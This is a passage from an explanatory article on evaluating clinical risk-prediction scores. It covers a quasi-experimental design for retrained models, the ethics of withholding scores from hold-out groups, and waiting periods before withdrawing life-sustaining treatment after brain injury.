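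Retraining complicates the comparison, because a patient who scores 10.1% this month might have scored 8% under last month's model. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating what each patient would have scored under the model versions and thresholds used over time, then comparing treated and untreated patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. The hospital must therefore keep its old models and the data it entered for each patient.

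The method was tested on a simulated heart disease prevention programme with room for 30% of patients. The threshold started at 10% and rose to about 18% as the programme adjusted to its capacity. The method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8). The true effect in the simulation was 24.7 points. The method has so far been tested only on simulated data.

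This design measures the effect of treatment, whereas a hold-out group measures the effect of using the score. The design also provides little information about patients far from the threshold. If masking has led to a score of 2% for someone whose risk without treatment is 30%, comparing patients near the 10% threshold will not reveal the mistake.

### Is it ethical to withhold a score?

The main objection to a hold-out group is that its members lose any benefit the score brings. Liley and colleagues acknowledge this and call for careful thought about the ethics. The objection is strongest when a trial has already shown that the score helps. In the earlier trial example, withholding a correct score from 1,000 patients would lead to about nine more deaths.

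Until a score has been tested, nobody knows whether patients are worse off with it or without it. In the two-group example, patients held out from the ordinary score would be better off. Their doctors could also still treat anyone they thought needed it.

A hospital can keep the hold-out group small and end the comparison once the answer is clear, but it needs a new comparison whenever it retrains the score. As with trials, a small hold-out group to protect against serious harm is easier to justify than the much larger one needed to measure a modest benefit. If a trial has already shown a benefit, a threshold design may be better because every patient gets a score.

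Doctors can reach the same pessimistic judgement without a score, so withholding it would not be enough when the decision is about life support. Hospitals can instead treat everyone fully for a set period before deciding. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports that the Neurocritical Care Society, a professional body for specialists in severe brain injury, recommends waiting at least 72 hours. Some evidence suggests that delay saves lives. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* (Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues, 2021) linked better survival after brain haemorrhage at one English hospital to fewer do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours.

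Waiting also has drawbacks. In the study by Morgenstern and colleagues, about a fifth of the patients were alive but bedridden after 90 days, an outcome some of them might not have wanted. Sembill and colleagues matched 69 German patients whose treatment was limited, and 9 of them had refused further treatment in an advance directive. A compulsory waiting period would mean treating patients like these 9 against their stated wishes.
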